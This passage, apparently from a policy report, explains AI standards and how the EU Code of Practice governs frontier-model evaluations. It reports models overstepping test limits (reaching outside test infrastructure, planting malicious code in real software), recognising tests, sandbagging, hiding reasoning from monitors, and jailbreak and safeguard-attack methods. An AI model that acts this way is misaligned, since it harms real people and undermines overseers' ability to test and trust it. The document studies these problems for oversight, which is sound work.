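This matters because the international standards were not written to match the Act. In a July 2026 webinar, BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. Neither standard covers the strategy for regulatory compliance, including conformity assessment, that Article 17 requires. JTC 21 therefore built EN 18286 around the article. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the drafters' tasks also included considering existing international standards that are consistent with EU values and fundamental rights.

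### NIST's zero drafts

NIST has tried to speed up standards development by writing the first version itself. In March 2025 it announced a pilot project to produce "zero drafts", which it develops with public comments and then submits to a private standards body as proposals. According to NIST, people involved in AI standards had repeatedly said they needed standards quickly and a wider range of experts to help write them, two aims that are hard to meet together.

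NIST will submit its drafts to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, SC 42. If both committees accept a proposal, SC 42 will develop it by consensus and may change it. NIST will then be "just one voice among many". Any resulting standard would be voluntary and, like other ISO/IEC standards, would carry no presumption of conformity in the EU.

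NIST chose two topics from a list of four. The first is testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), and the second is the documentation of datasets and models.

#### The outline on testing

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) is an outline with five clauses and two appendices. After short clauses on scope and references, Clause 3 defines the terms and Clause 4 explains how they relate:

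- **Evaluation** is the broadest term. It means determining whether, or how far, something meets a defined set of criteria by a documented method.
- **Verification** is an evaluation against a specification, such as whether the CV-screening tool can read every file format in the contract.
- **Validation** is an evaluation against the intended use, such as whether the tool helps a particular employer find good accountants.
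- **Testing** is one method of evaluation. It follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure to determine measurable characteristics.

These definitions do not fully match the AI Act, in which "validation data" are used to adjust a system during development. A company that works under both should state which meaning it is using, or a reader could mistake tuning for evidence that the product works.

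Clause 4 also deals with the limits of evaluation. Large models are too complex to analyse part by part, people may use a system differently from how evaluators did, and results can go out of date. Evaluators should therefore report what they could and could not measure, how uncertain the results are, how far they generalise, which conditions affected them, and why they made their main choices. For the CV-screening tool, evaluators would have to report that the test left recall for disabled applicants uncertain.

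Clause 5 covers the organisation behind the test, including its budget, its skills and the independence of its assessors. It also explains how to turn a broad objective into something measurable. For example, a company that tests only the model to find out whether its AI system is secure will miss weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure. One appendix will give practical examples, and the other will list methods with their strengths and weaknesses.

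NIST deliberately left detailed technical instructions out of the outline because it thinks the field is changing too fast to standardise them. It gives some of these instructions in separate guidance on benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2. A standard based on the outline would give evaluators a shared vocabulary and better explanations of uncertainty, but two companies could follow it and still use incompatible metrics.

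Hugging Face (2025), which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, objected that AI evaluation "is not limited to TEVV". Its examples include benchmarking, exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact. NIST's outline already treats evaluation as broader than testing and mentions benchmarking as a method, so the disagreement is partly about terminology. But NIST plans to describe most individual methods only in an appendix, if at all, so the practices Hugging Face listed could get little attention.

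NIST took comments on the outline until September 2025. It had not yet published a full draft when it updated the project page on 30 July 2026.

#### The draft on documentation

The second zero draft is further along: NIST published an initial public draft in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) proposes seven main fields for documenting a dataset and eight for a model.

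| Field | Dataset | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Optional |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Optional |
| Composition and provenance | Recommended | Not included |
| Design | Not included | Optional |
| Training | Not included | Optional |
| Evaluation | Optional | Optional |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Optional |
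| Governance | Recommended | Recommended |

The evaluation field for a model can hold test protocols, datasets, numerical results and risk analyses. The field is optional, so a developer could conform to the basic template with a document that identifies the model but doesn't report how well it performed.

The draft adds optional, stricter "profiles". If a dataset has a defined purpose, the default dataset profile requires the publisher to describe how it checked the data's quality and suitability, and what it found. The profile recommends describing the annotators, who for the CV-screening tool would be the recruiters who judged which applicants were qualified. Reporting the dataset's size remains optional, although readers need it to work out how uncertain a test result is.

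Anyone may write another profile, provided it does not contradict the basic template. An industry group could write one that requires evaluation results, sample sizes and confidence intervals for recruitment tools. The flexible template makes the standard easier for many kinds of organisation to adopt, but leaves the hardest decisions about reporting to whoever writes the profiles.

The main dispute over this draft is about its scope. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, asked NIST for clearer guidance on documenting whole systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. In its earlier outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025), NIST acknowledged substantial interest in system documentation but argued that researchers had studied it less thoroughly. The July draft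 still excludes it. Amironesei and Dunietz write that NIST has found no principled way to include some components, such as filters on a model's output, while leaving out others.

A completed NIST template could supply only part of the technical documentation under the AI Act, because that documentation covers the whole system and not just the model. For example, a CV-screening tool may reject people because of a cut-off that the company applies to the model's scores, and model documentation need not mention that cut-off.

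### Who should write the standards

In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees the AI standards. According to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*, the group argued that CEN and CENELEC do not have to publish the names of the people involved or the minutes of their meetings, and that the Commission had not ensured a balance of interests. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* quotes the group's researcher Bram Vranken, who called the delegation of public policymaking to a private body "deeply problematic" and pointed out that these standards deal with fundamental rights, fairness and bias.

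The bias metric a standard uses can determine whether a system passes. A CV-screening tool can have equal recall but unequal selection rates for two groups, so it could pass under a standard that compares recall and fail under one that compares selection rates. Choosing between these metrics means deciding what counts as fair treatment.

Industry has an advantage in making such choices because companies can pay staff to attend years of meetings, while small charities and groups representing disabled applicants often cannot. However, a committee without developers might write tests that nobody can run.

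The European Commission (2025) replied to Corporate Europe Observatory that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies and that it is not responsible for what they write or how they write it. The Commission can only review finished standards and decide whether to endorse them. According to its *General FAQ*, this review assesses whether a standard is compatible with the Act.

Supporters of the process can also point to participants from outside industry. JTC 21 has a task group on inclusiveness, and trade unions take part in its plenary meetings. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

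These replies answer only part of the objection. The Commission can reject a standard that conflicts with the Act, but a standard based on recall and one based on selection rates could both be compatible with it. In that case, the committee has made the value judgement before the Commission's review begins. Unions and consumer groups take part alongside industry, but outsiders cannot judge how much influence each side has without participants' names and meeting minutes.

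The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025. On 27 November 2026, she asked the Commission to improve transparency around the development of EU standards for AI (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

NIST's process is more open at the start, because anyone can read its drafts and comments may become public. It may become less open once a text reaches INCITS/AI and SC 42, where committee members can rewrite it. The stakes are also lower, because companies can ignore a voluntary standard, whereas a European standard with a presumption of conformity influences what authorities accept as proof that a product is lawful.

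## Evaluating the most capable models under the EU Code of Practice

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act requires state-of-the-art evaluations, including documented adversarial tests to identify and reduce systemic risks. It does not list these risks, nor does it specify how hard the testers must try or how certain they must be before the provider releases the model.

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in much of this detail. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups of independent experts that drafted it. On its official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission calls the Code an adequate voluntary tool. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test frontier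 models.

Suppose a company that has signed the Code wants to release a new language model and needs to know whether the model could help criminals break into computer systems. The company and its figures are invented.

### Choosing what to test for

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack:** the model could make such weapons much easier to obtain or more destructive. Accidents count too.
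- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by finding flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

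A signatory must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health and concentration of power. A risk is systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Even a serious harm would fail the first condition if much weaker models caused it just as easily.

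For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. In the company's cyber scenario, a gang of five criminals uses the model to find an unknown flaw in open-source software that hospitals run, then locks the hospitals' files and demands a ransom. To test for this scenario, the company has to give the model real code to search and the tools that such a gang would have, because an exam on security concepts would reveal little about it.

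### Light checks and the full assessment

Under Measure 1.2, the company must run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, during development, at trigger points it has chosen and justified in its safety framework. A trigger point could be a certain amount of training compute or the day the model gets access to a new tool. These evaluations need not meet the Code's standards of rigour, but if one gives a worrying result, the company must test more widely or deeply, or begin a full assessment.

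The company must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market. It identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It can reuse earlier results that are still valid. After release, it must repeat the assessment if it has reason to think its conclusion no longer holds. It must also repeat the assessment every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

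A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, and the Code sets no date for a full assessment during that time. The light checks apply, but how much they catch depends on the trigger points the developer chose. This weakness is especially relevant to loss of control. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic harm from a misaligned model is more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use.

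### Making the results accurate and repeatable

Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". The Code defines "state-of-the-art" as the forefront of research and technology, beyond the best practice that providers already accept. A signatory therefore cannot defend a weak test by showing that its competitors use the same one.

The company may choose among many methods, including benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and human uplift studies, which compare people's performance with and without the model. Some testing must be open-ended, so that testers can notice behaviour they had not planned to look for.

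Appendix 3.1 requires the evaluations in the full assessment to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary suggests ways to show each.

| Requirement | Meaning | Examples of how to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is accurate for the test as run and free of flaws in method | Large enough samples; tests of statistical significance and power; keeping test data out of training; repeat runs under varied conditions; inspection of transcripts; graders who do not know which model they are marking |
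| External validity | The result is a sound guide to behaviour outside the test | A record of the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how varied it is |
| Reproducibility | Others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | Peer review; repetition by independent parties; secure release of data, code and elicitation methods to the AI Office; use of public tools and technical standards |

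A small sample can hide a real difference between two models. Suppose the company gives its old and new models 50 separate hacking tasks each. The old model solves 10 and the new one 15, a rise from 20 to 30 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the difference is

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/50 + 0.3 × 0.7/50) = 0.10 ± 0.17,

so the new model could be 27 percentage points better or 7 points worse. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true rise of this size, the company would need about 290 tasks for each model, or probably fewer if it gave both models the same tasks and compared them task by task. Running the same 50 tasks many times would reduce the effect of luck within each task, but would not show how the models perform on other tasks.

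A large sample does not help if the tasks are broken. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, once misconfigured a cyber evaluation so that it was impossible to solve. After a security alert, AISI found that the model had tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure. A table of scores would have recorded only a failed task, but the transcript showed that the task was faulty and that the model would go well beyond its instructions, which is relevant to loss of control. AISI also built an automated monitor to count cheating attempts, but treats its counts as a lower bound because the monitor may miss some.

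External validity is harder to achieve safely. AISI gave AI agents internet access in a cyber test because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents used it to act against real people and systems outside the task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its evaluation work only after tightening internet controls and adding real-time monitoring. Tighter controls make such an incident less likely but can also make the test less realistic.

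Reproducibility can conflict with secrecy. If the company published its hacking tasks, attackers could learn from them, and the tasks could end up in the training data of later models. Sharing the tasks securely with the AI Office reduces both risks, but fewer people can then check the work.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the tester used a poor prompt, allowed too little time or left out a necessary tool. Elicitation means ruling out the second kind of failure. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation, such as improving prompts, adding tools, allowing more computing time and fine-tuning the model (training it further on relevant examples).

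Under the Code, the company must at least match the elicitation skills of the people who would misuse the model in its scenarios, and it must test the model in the setting where it expects customers to use it. A test in a plain chat window would be inadequate for a model that customers will run as a coding agent with terminal access.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the tools. Suppose the model has a 5 per cent chance of producing a working attack each time it tries. If the gang can try 50 times, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

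1 − 0.95^50 = 0.92.

The gang can easily see which attempt worked, so a reported success rate of 5 per cent would badly understate the danger.

Refusals can also hide ability, since a model that declines to write malware may still be able to write it, and an attacker might get around the refusal. Testers therefore often use a "helpful-only" version, which has little or no safety training. Anthropic used a variant of Claude Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training to measure how well the model could run a simulated covert influence campaign (*System Card*, 2026).

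### Attacking the safeguards

If the helpful-only version proves dangerous, the company may still be able to release the model with safeguards, such as filters that block requests for malware. Appendix 3.3 then requires the company to test those safeguards under attack. The more its case for release depends on a safeguard, the more thorough the tests must be. The company must consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has bypassed it and how likely it is to become less effective.

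A fixed list of forbidden requests is a weak test, because attackers will rephrase a request that fails. The company should let skilled testers adapt their attacks to the filter and use jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards). If it plans to publish the model's weights, it also needs to test how easily someone could remove the safety training by fine-tuning.

Even a thorough search can't prove that safeguards have no serious weakness. Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak" in Claude Opus 5.5 but still chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks because of the model's capabilities. It was also working to reduce false positives, in which its filters block harmless requests. Tests of safeguards need to measure false positives too, because otherwise a company could get a perfect security score by blocking every request.

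### People, access and time

Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, so a team testing for biological weapons risk needs biologists as well as machine-learning engineers. Testers can show suitable expertise through a relevant PhD, a widely used evaluation method they developed, or three years' work in the field.

The testers need enough access to the model, which can include its written reasoning, its internal activity and a helpful-only version. They also need past test results, adequate computing power, and engineers who can find bugs or refusals that lower the scores. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough testing time for most risks and evaluation methods.

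The same standards apply to the independent external evaluators that a signatory must normally involve. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, had 10 business days to run its own tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) called its work a preliminary assessment of the model's ability to do AI research, and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. The shorter period does not show that Anthropic breached the Code, because the Code gives 20 days only as an example and METR's tests supplemented other evidence. But 10 business days leave little time to build a new test, fix its bugs and run it again.

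### From test scores to a decision

To get from test scores to an estimate of risk, the company must model how the harm could occur and estimate its probability and severity (Measures 3.3 and 3.4). The estimate can be a word such as "moderate" or a range of probabilities and costs in euros.

Suppose the company estimates that 200 gangs a year try to attack hospitals. It thinks that 1 per cent would succeed without the model and 3 per cent with it, and that each successful attack costs €50 million. The model would then add

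200 × (0.03 − 0.01) × €50 million = €200 million

in expected damage a year. Evaluations mainly inform the 3 per cent. If better tests narrowed that figure to between 2 and 5 per cent, the model would add between two and eight attacks a year. But if the number of gangs could be anywhere from 50 to 1,000, the original success rates would imply between one and 20 extra attacks. Testing the model more would not reduce that uncertainty.

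The company then compares its findings with risk tiers it has defined. Under Measure 4.1, the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though they can also use other measures, and must include at least one that the model has not reached. Anthropic's CB-1 tier covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 tier covers help with novel ones. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

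Measurable tiers can still leave a lot to judgement. Anthropic asked teams of experts to work on biological problems with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model had not reached CB-2 but asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". If a company does not set that number before the test, it can decide afterwards which result matters more.

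The company must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, safeguards that fail and later improvements in the model's capabilities. The Code does not set the size of this margin. Suppose the company's next cyber tier begins when a model solves 50 per cent of a set of hard tasks. The new model solves 95 of 250, or 38 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 32 to 44. Better tools raised earlier models' scores by 8 points in the six months after release. Adding 8 points to the upper end of the interval gives 52 per cent, so a cautious company would apply the safeguards for the higher tier now.

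Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again. As with the CV-screening tool, the company sets its own pass mark and decides whether it has passed, but here it must justify both to the AI Office in its Model Report.

### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

Fully testing every small variant of a model would waste effort, so Appendix 2 lets a signatory compare a new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have gone through the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published. The signatory must also know enough about the reference model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

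The new model qualifies for a risk if it raises no materially different scenarios, scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The signatory then does not need external evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly updates.

The exemption suits a smaller, cheaper version of a model that the company has already tested. It has two weaknesses. First, a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody assessed it to the Code's standard. Second, signatories may disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that do not materially increase the risk. If each new model became the reference for the next, many minor increases could add up to a large one. The AI Office could prevent this by asking signatories to compare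 each new model with the last one that had full external testing.

### When a model recognises the test

The Code requires signatories to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers. Its definition of deception includes a model "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing". Deliberate underperformance is known as sandbagging. A model might also behave better in a test than it would elsewhere.

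When a model recognises that it is being tested, some results become less reliable than others. If the model writes a working attack, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it knew about the test. A failure is more ambiguous, because the model may not have tried. Good behaviour is the hardest result to interpret, because a model that declines to sabotage its user's work in a test might act differently if it believed the consequences were real.

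This is now a practical problem. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it follows its intended goals) in 96 per cent of cases. Anthropic had already reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

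The results in that 96 per cent may still be valid, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and then conclude that it isn't, or behave the same way regardless. The figure also needs a comparison with ordinary use. If the model had the same thought in 96 per cent of its real tasks, it would be suspicious in general but unable to tell tests from real use.

The finding does mean that testers can infer less from good behaviour. Suppose the invented company runs 1,000 tests for sabotage and sees none. If all 1,000 are a fair sample of real behaviour, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.3 per cent. If the model considers that it might be in a test in 960 of them, and the company trusts only the other 40, that limit rises to about 7 per cent. Even those 40 may mislead, because the tasks may be unusually simple or the model may have recognised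 the test without writing that down.

Testers can check the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, but this is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's work, says that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

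Another method is to examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic did this for Mythos 5.2 and scored how far awareness of a test shaped the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Anthropic linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts from its automated behaviour tests, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers need that estimate to know how far to adjust the test results.

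Researchers can try to measure the effect by suppressing the internal patterns associated with recognising a test, then running the test again. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the experiments, reports that the model then cooperated more with misuse and harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Even with suppression, it misbehaved less than two older models did without it. These results suggest that ordinary tests made the model look more resistant to misuse than it was. But suppression can change behaviour in ways unrelated to recognising tests, so researchers should compare its effects with those of equally strong but irrelevant changes to the model's internal activity.

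Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models behaved better but disagree over whether this was because of improved training or because the models recognised the tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Evaluators also try to make tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed models as research assistants in a simulated AI company and tested whether they would sabotage safety research, and whether they could tell such simulations from real deployment. Checking whether models can recognise each important test would show which results deserve less trust. Where privacy rules allow, a developer can also compare test results with the model's behaviour in real use, but much of that evidence arrives only after release.

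A model's belief that it is being tested should not excuse bad results either. During the AISI cyber test that went wrong, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software that real people maintained. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulations. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model believed it was in a simulation.

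A company following this advice would count bad behaviour in full but give good behaviour less weight the more often the model recognised the test. It would also widen its safety margin for loss of control. The glossary suggests that a signatory can show external validity by documenting how a test differs from the real world. This is not enough for tests of the latest models' behaviour, because a signatory could describe every difference accurately and still not know how the model behaves when it detects no test.

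### How much testing is proportionate

All this work costs money and can delay a release. The EU's principle of proportionality limits how much of it the regulator can demand, because measures must be suitable, necessary and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) applies this principle to model evaluations. Its two lead authors work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

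They call an evaluation suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, tied to that risk, scientifically rigorous and able to detect meaningful changes in performance. A test on which every new model gets a perfect score would not meet the last condition. An evaluation is necessary if no less burdensome one is at least as informative, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh the value of the information.

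Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with three sets of tests for finding and exploiting flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap to run and points the model to code that contains artificial flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to be dangerous, but success is only weak evidence of risk. BountyBench is closer to the work of human security experts and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers more flaws, gives stronger statistical evidence and appears to be the most expensive. Each can be the least burdensome way to get a given level of information, so none is redundant. A regulator could require HonestCyberEval first and the others only if the results were worrying or unclear.

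The article gives no prices, but invented ones show who would benefit. Suppose the three tests cost €5,000, €50,000 and €500,000. Running the most expensive test on ten models would cost €5 million. If the first test cleared seven models and the second cleared two more, the total would be

10 × €5,000 + 3 × €50,000 + €500,000 = €700,000.

Almost all the savings go to providers of weaker models. The provider of the one model that reaches the last test pays €555,000, slightly more than if it had started with that test.

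In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's lead drafters said they had written it for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures other than computing power, or give providers a quick way to contest their classification. Requirements that are reasonable for a frontier company could be excessive for a small one whose model is years behind.

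For frontier developers, delay may matter more than the cost of the tests. Mougan and colleagues would weigh the burden of testing against a provider's size and consider how far its constraints are "self-inflicted". On that view, a launch date the company chose is a poor reason to cut testing from 20 days to ten. They also give considerable weight to continuing to test until evaluators have adequate confidence in their estimate, in line with the EU's precautionary principle.

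Starting with cheap tests is sensible, but it works only if the scores reflect the model's full capability. A model that can recognise a simple test and deliberately fail it could avoid the closer examination it needs. A regulator that relies on screening should therefore require evidence of good elicitation before accepting a low score, such as results from a second run after fine-tuning the model on similar tasks. This would make screening more expensive, but probably still far cheaper than running the full set of tests on every model.

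## What developers must report about model evaluations

The AI Office can't interpret a score without knowing how the developer produced it. A low score on a hacking test could mean that the model is harmless, that the testers gave it poor tools, or that the grader made mistakes. The AI Act and the Code require developers to record how they produced their scores in three documents.

| Document | Models | Readers | What it must contain about evaluations |
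|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All general-purpose models, except most open-source ones | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Testing process and results |
| Model Report | Signatories' models with systemic risk | AI Office, without asking | Methods, results and sample transcripts |
| Public summary | Some of the models that need a Model Report | Anyone | High-level description of the results |

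### The technical documentation

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires every provider to document its model's testing process and "the results of its evaluation" (European Commission, *Article 53*). The Act's *Annex XI* (2024) lists the minimum contents of this documentation, which depend on the model's size and risk. For models with systemic risk, the annex's second section also requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results.

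*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) presents the Code's *Model Documentation Form* as a single place to compile the information that Article 53 and its annexes require. The form has no field for evaluation results, though it requires providers to describe their test data and report the energy used for training to two significant figures.

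The form follows Annex XI's minimum list for all models, which covers test data but not test results. Since Article 53 requires the results, a provider that only fills in the form may have incomplete documentation. Attaching the test reports would be safer. For models with systemic risk, Measure 10.1 of the Code does require a detailed description of the evaluations and their results.

The gap also affects companies that build on a model. Suppose the CV-screening company from the earlier example uses another firm's language model. From the form, it learns the model's intended uses, its input limits, how the developer cleaned its data and the general type of source, such as web crawling. Only the authorities learn the size of the test data and how the developer selected it. The company can ask for anything else it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and a signatory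 must normally answer within 14 days, subject to protection for trade secrets. The company should ask for results on tasks similar to its own, such as extracting job histories from Polish CVs.

Signatories must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model went on the market, so that an authority investigating a failure years later can see what the provider had recorded at the time. Each request for documentation must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only strictly necessary items. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

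### The confidential Model Report

The Code's Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio et al.) requires far more detail. The table shows what the invented company whose new model solved 95 of 250 hard hacking tasks might report under Measure 7.3.

| Item | Possible entry for the hacking test |
|---|---|
| How the company ran the test | One attempt at each task, with an eight-hour limit, on an isolated network |
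| Tests and tasks | Find and exploit flaws in software of the kind that hospitals use |
| Scoring | A program checks whether the attack works on a fresh copy of the software |
| Elicitation | Helpful-only version with debugging tools, fine-tuned on similar tasks |
| Human baseline, where applicable | Professional security testers solved 60 per cent, with a day for each task |
| Other model versions and settings | The previous model solved 22 per cent; the new one solved 4 per cent with its safeguards on |
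| All relevant results | 95 of 250 solved (38 per cent), plus the results of the other relevant cyber tests |
| Samples | At least five random transcripts, plus any that materially affect the understanding of the risk |

These details change what the 38 per cent means. The human baseline shows that the model still performs worse than professionals on these tasks, although it could greatly help a gang without professional skills. The comparison between settings shows that the model solves more than nine times as many tasks without safeguards, so the company is relying heavily on them. The AI Office would have good reason to look closely at how the company tested them.

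The company must report "all results" that are relevant to understanding the systemic risks, so it can't lawfully run several relevant tests and report only the most reassuring. But the company initially decides which results are relevant. For example, it might leave out a high score that it believes a bug inflated, and the AI Office might disagree. Under Measure 10.1, the AI Office can request a description of the evaluations conducted under the chapter and compare it with the Model Report. A list of excluded tests, with reasons, would make this comparison easier, but Measure 7.3 does not expressly require one.

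Under Measure 7.2, the company must also use the Model Report to justify why the risks are acceptable, describe its safety margins and name foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. For the hacking model, one condition might be that better tools raise the score above 50 per cent, where the company's next risk tier begins. Writing this down makes it harder for the company to dismiss such a score later.

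### What five random samples can reveal

A reader with a transcript can see whether the model refused the task, whether its tools failed and whether the grader accepted an attack that didn't work. The samples have to be random because a company that chose them could pick five that showed no faults. Selected examples also don't show how common a fault is.

If a share q of all transcripts contains a visible fault, the chance that at least one of five random transcripts contains it is

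1 − (1 − q)^5.

If a fault appears in half the transcripts, a reader of five samples has a 97 per cent chance of seeing it. If it appears in one transcript in ten, the chance is only 41 per cent, and the reader would need 29 transcripts to raise it to 95 per cent. Five samples are therefore enough to expose a badly broken test but will often miss a less common fault.

Five random transcripts are also too few to confirm a score. If the model solved 95 of the 250 tasks, there is a 9 per cent chance that none of the five shows a success. A reader who checked 100 random transcripts could estimate the score to within about 7 percentage points. The Code requires signatories to supply a "sufficiently large number" of further random samples if the AI Office asks.

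The company draws the first five samples itself, so the AI Office has to trust that the company drew them at random. When the AI Office asks for more samples, it could request a numbered list of all the runs and choose from the list itself.

### Deadlines and updates

The company must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, and may redact passages only if national security law requires it. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before launch, so a company can launch the model the same day it delivers the report, before the office has had time to read it.

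The company can also deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must contain the reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but it need not contain the evaluation results and samples that Measure 7.3 requires. If a model that can find new flaws in hospital software went on sale on Monday 7 September, the AI Office might not see the results until Monday 28 September, three weeks later.

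After release, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Examples include a serious incident, access to new tools, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. If the company changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment and the report before releasing the change. It then has five business days to give the AI Office the confirmed update.

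The company must provide an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model is exempt as "similarly safe or safer", if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model's capabilities, propensities (tendencies) and affordances (such as its access to tools) have not changed since the last report.

The company must keep its detailed description of the evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. This duty does not expressly cover the raw transcripts or the test code, which an investigator would need to regrade the answers or rerun the test.

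These deadlines depend on a model's release in the EU, but the duty to assess risk can start earlier. In April 2026, when Anthropic had not yet released its cybersecurity models in the EU, a Commission spokesman said that the Code's signatories must assess and mitigate risks from services that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (Landauro, 2026, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*). A signatory could therefore have to assess a model before it owes a Model Report on it.

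### When the public gets a summary

Article 53 requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, but not of their test results. Measure 10.2 of the Code requires signatories to publish a summary of their Model Report, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must describe, at a high level, the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards. Signatories may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they do not need to publish a summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model.

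The hacking example probably meets the condition. If the public knew that the model could find new flaws in hospital software, the software's maintainers could look for the flaws first. But the company could argue that a sentence calling the risk "moderate" and the safeguards "effective" is a high-level description. Such a summary would omit the score, the human baseline and the elicitation methods, so readers could not check it.

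### Who signed the Code

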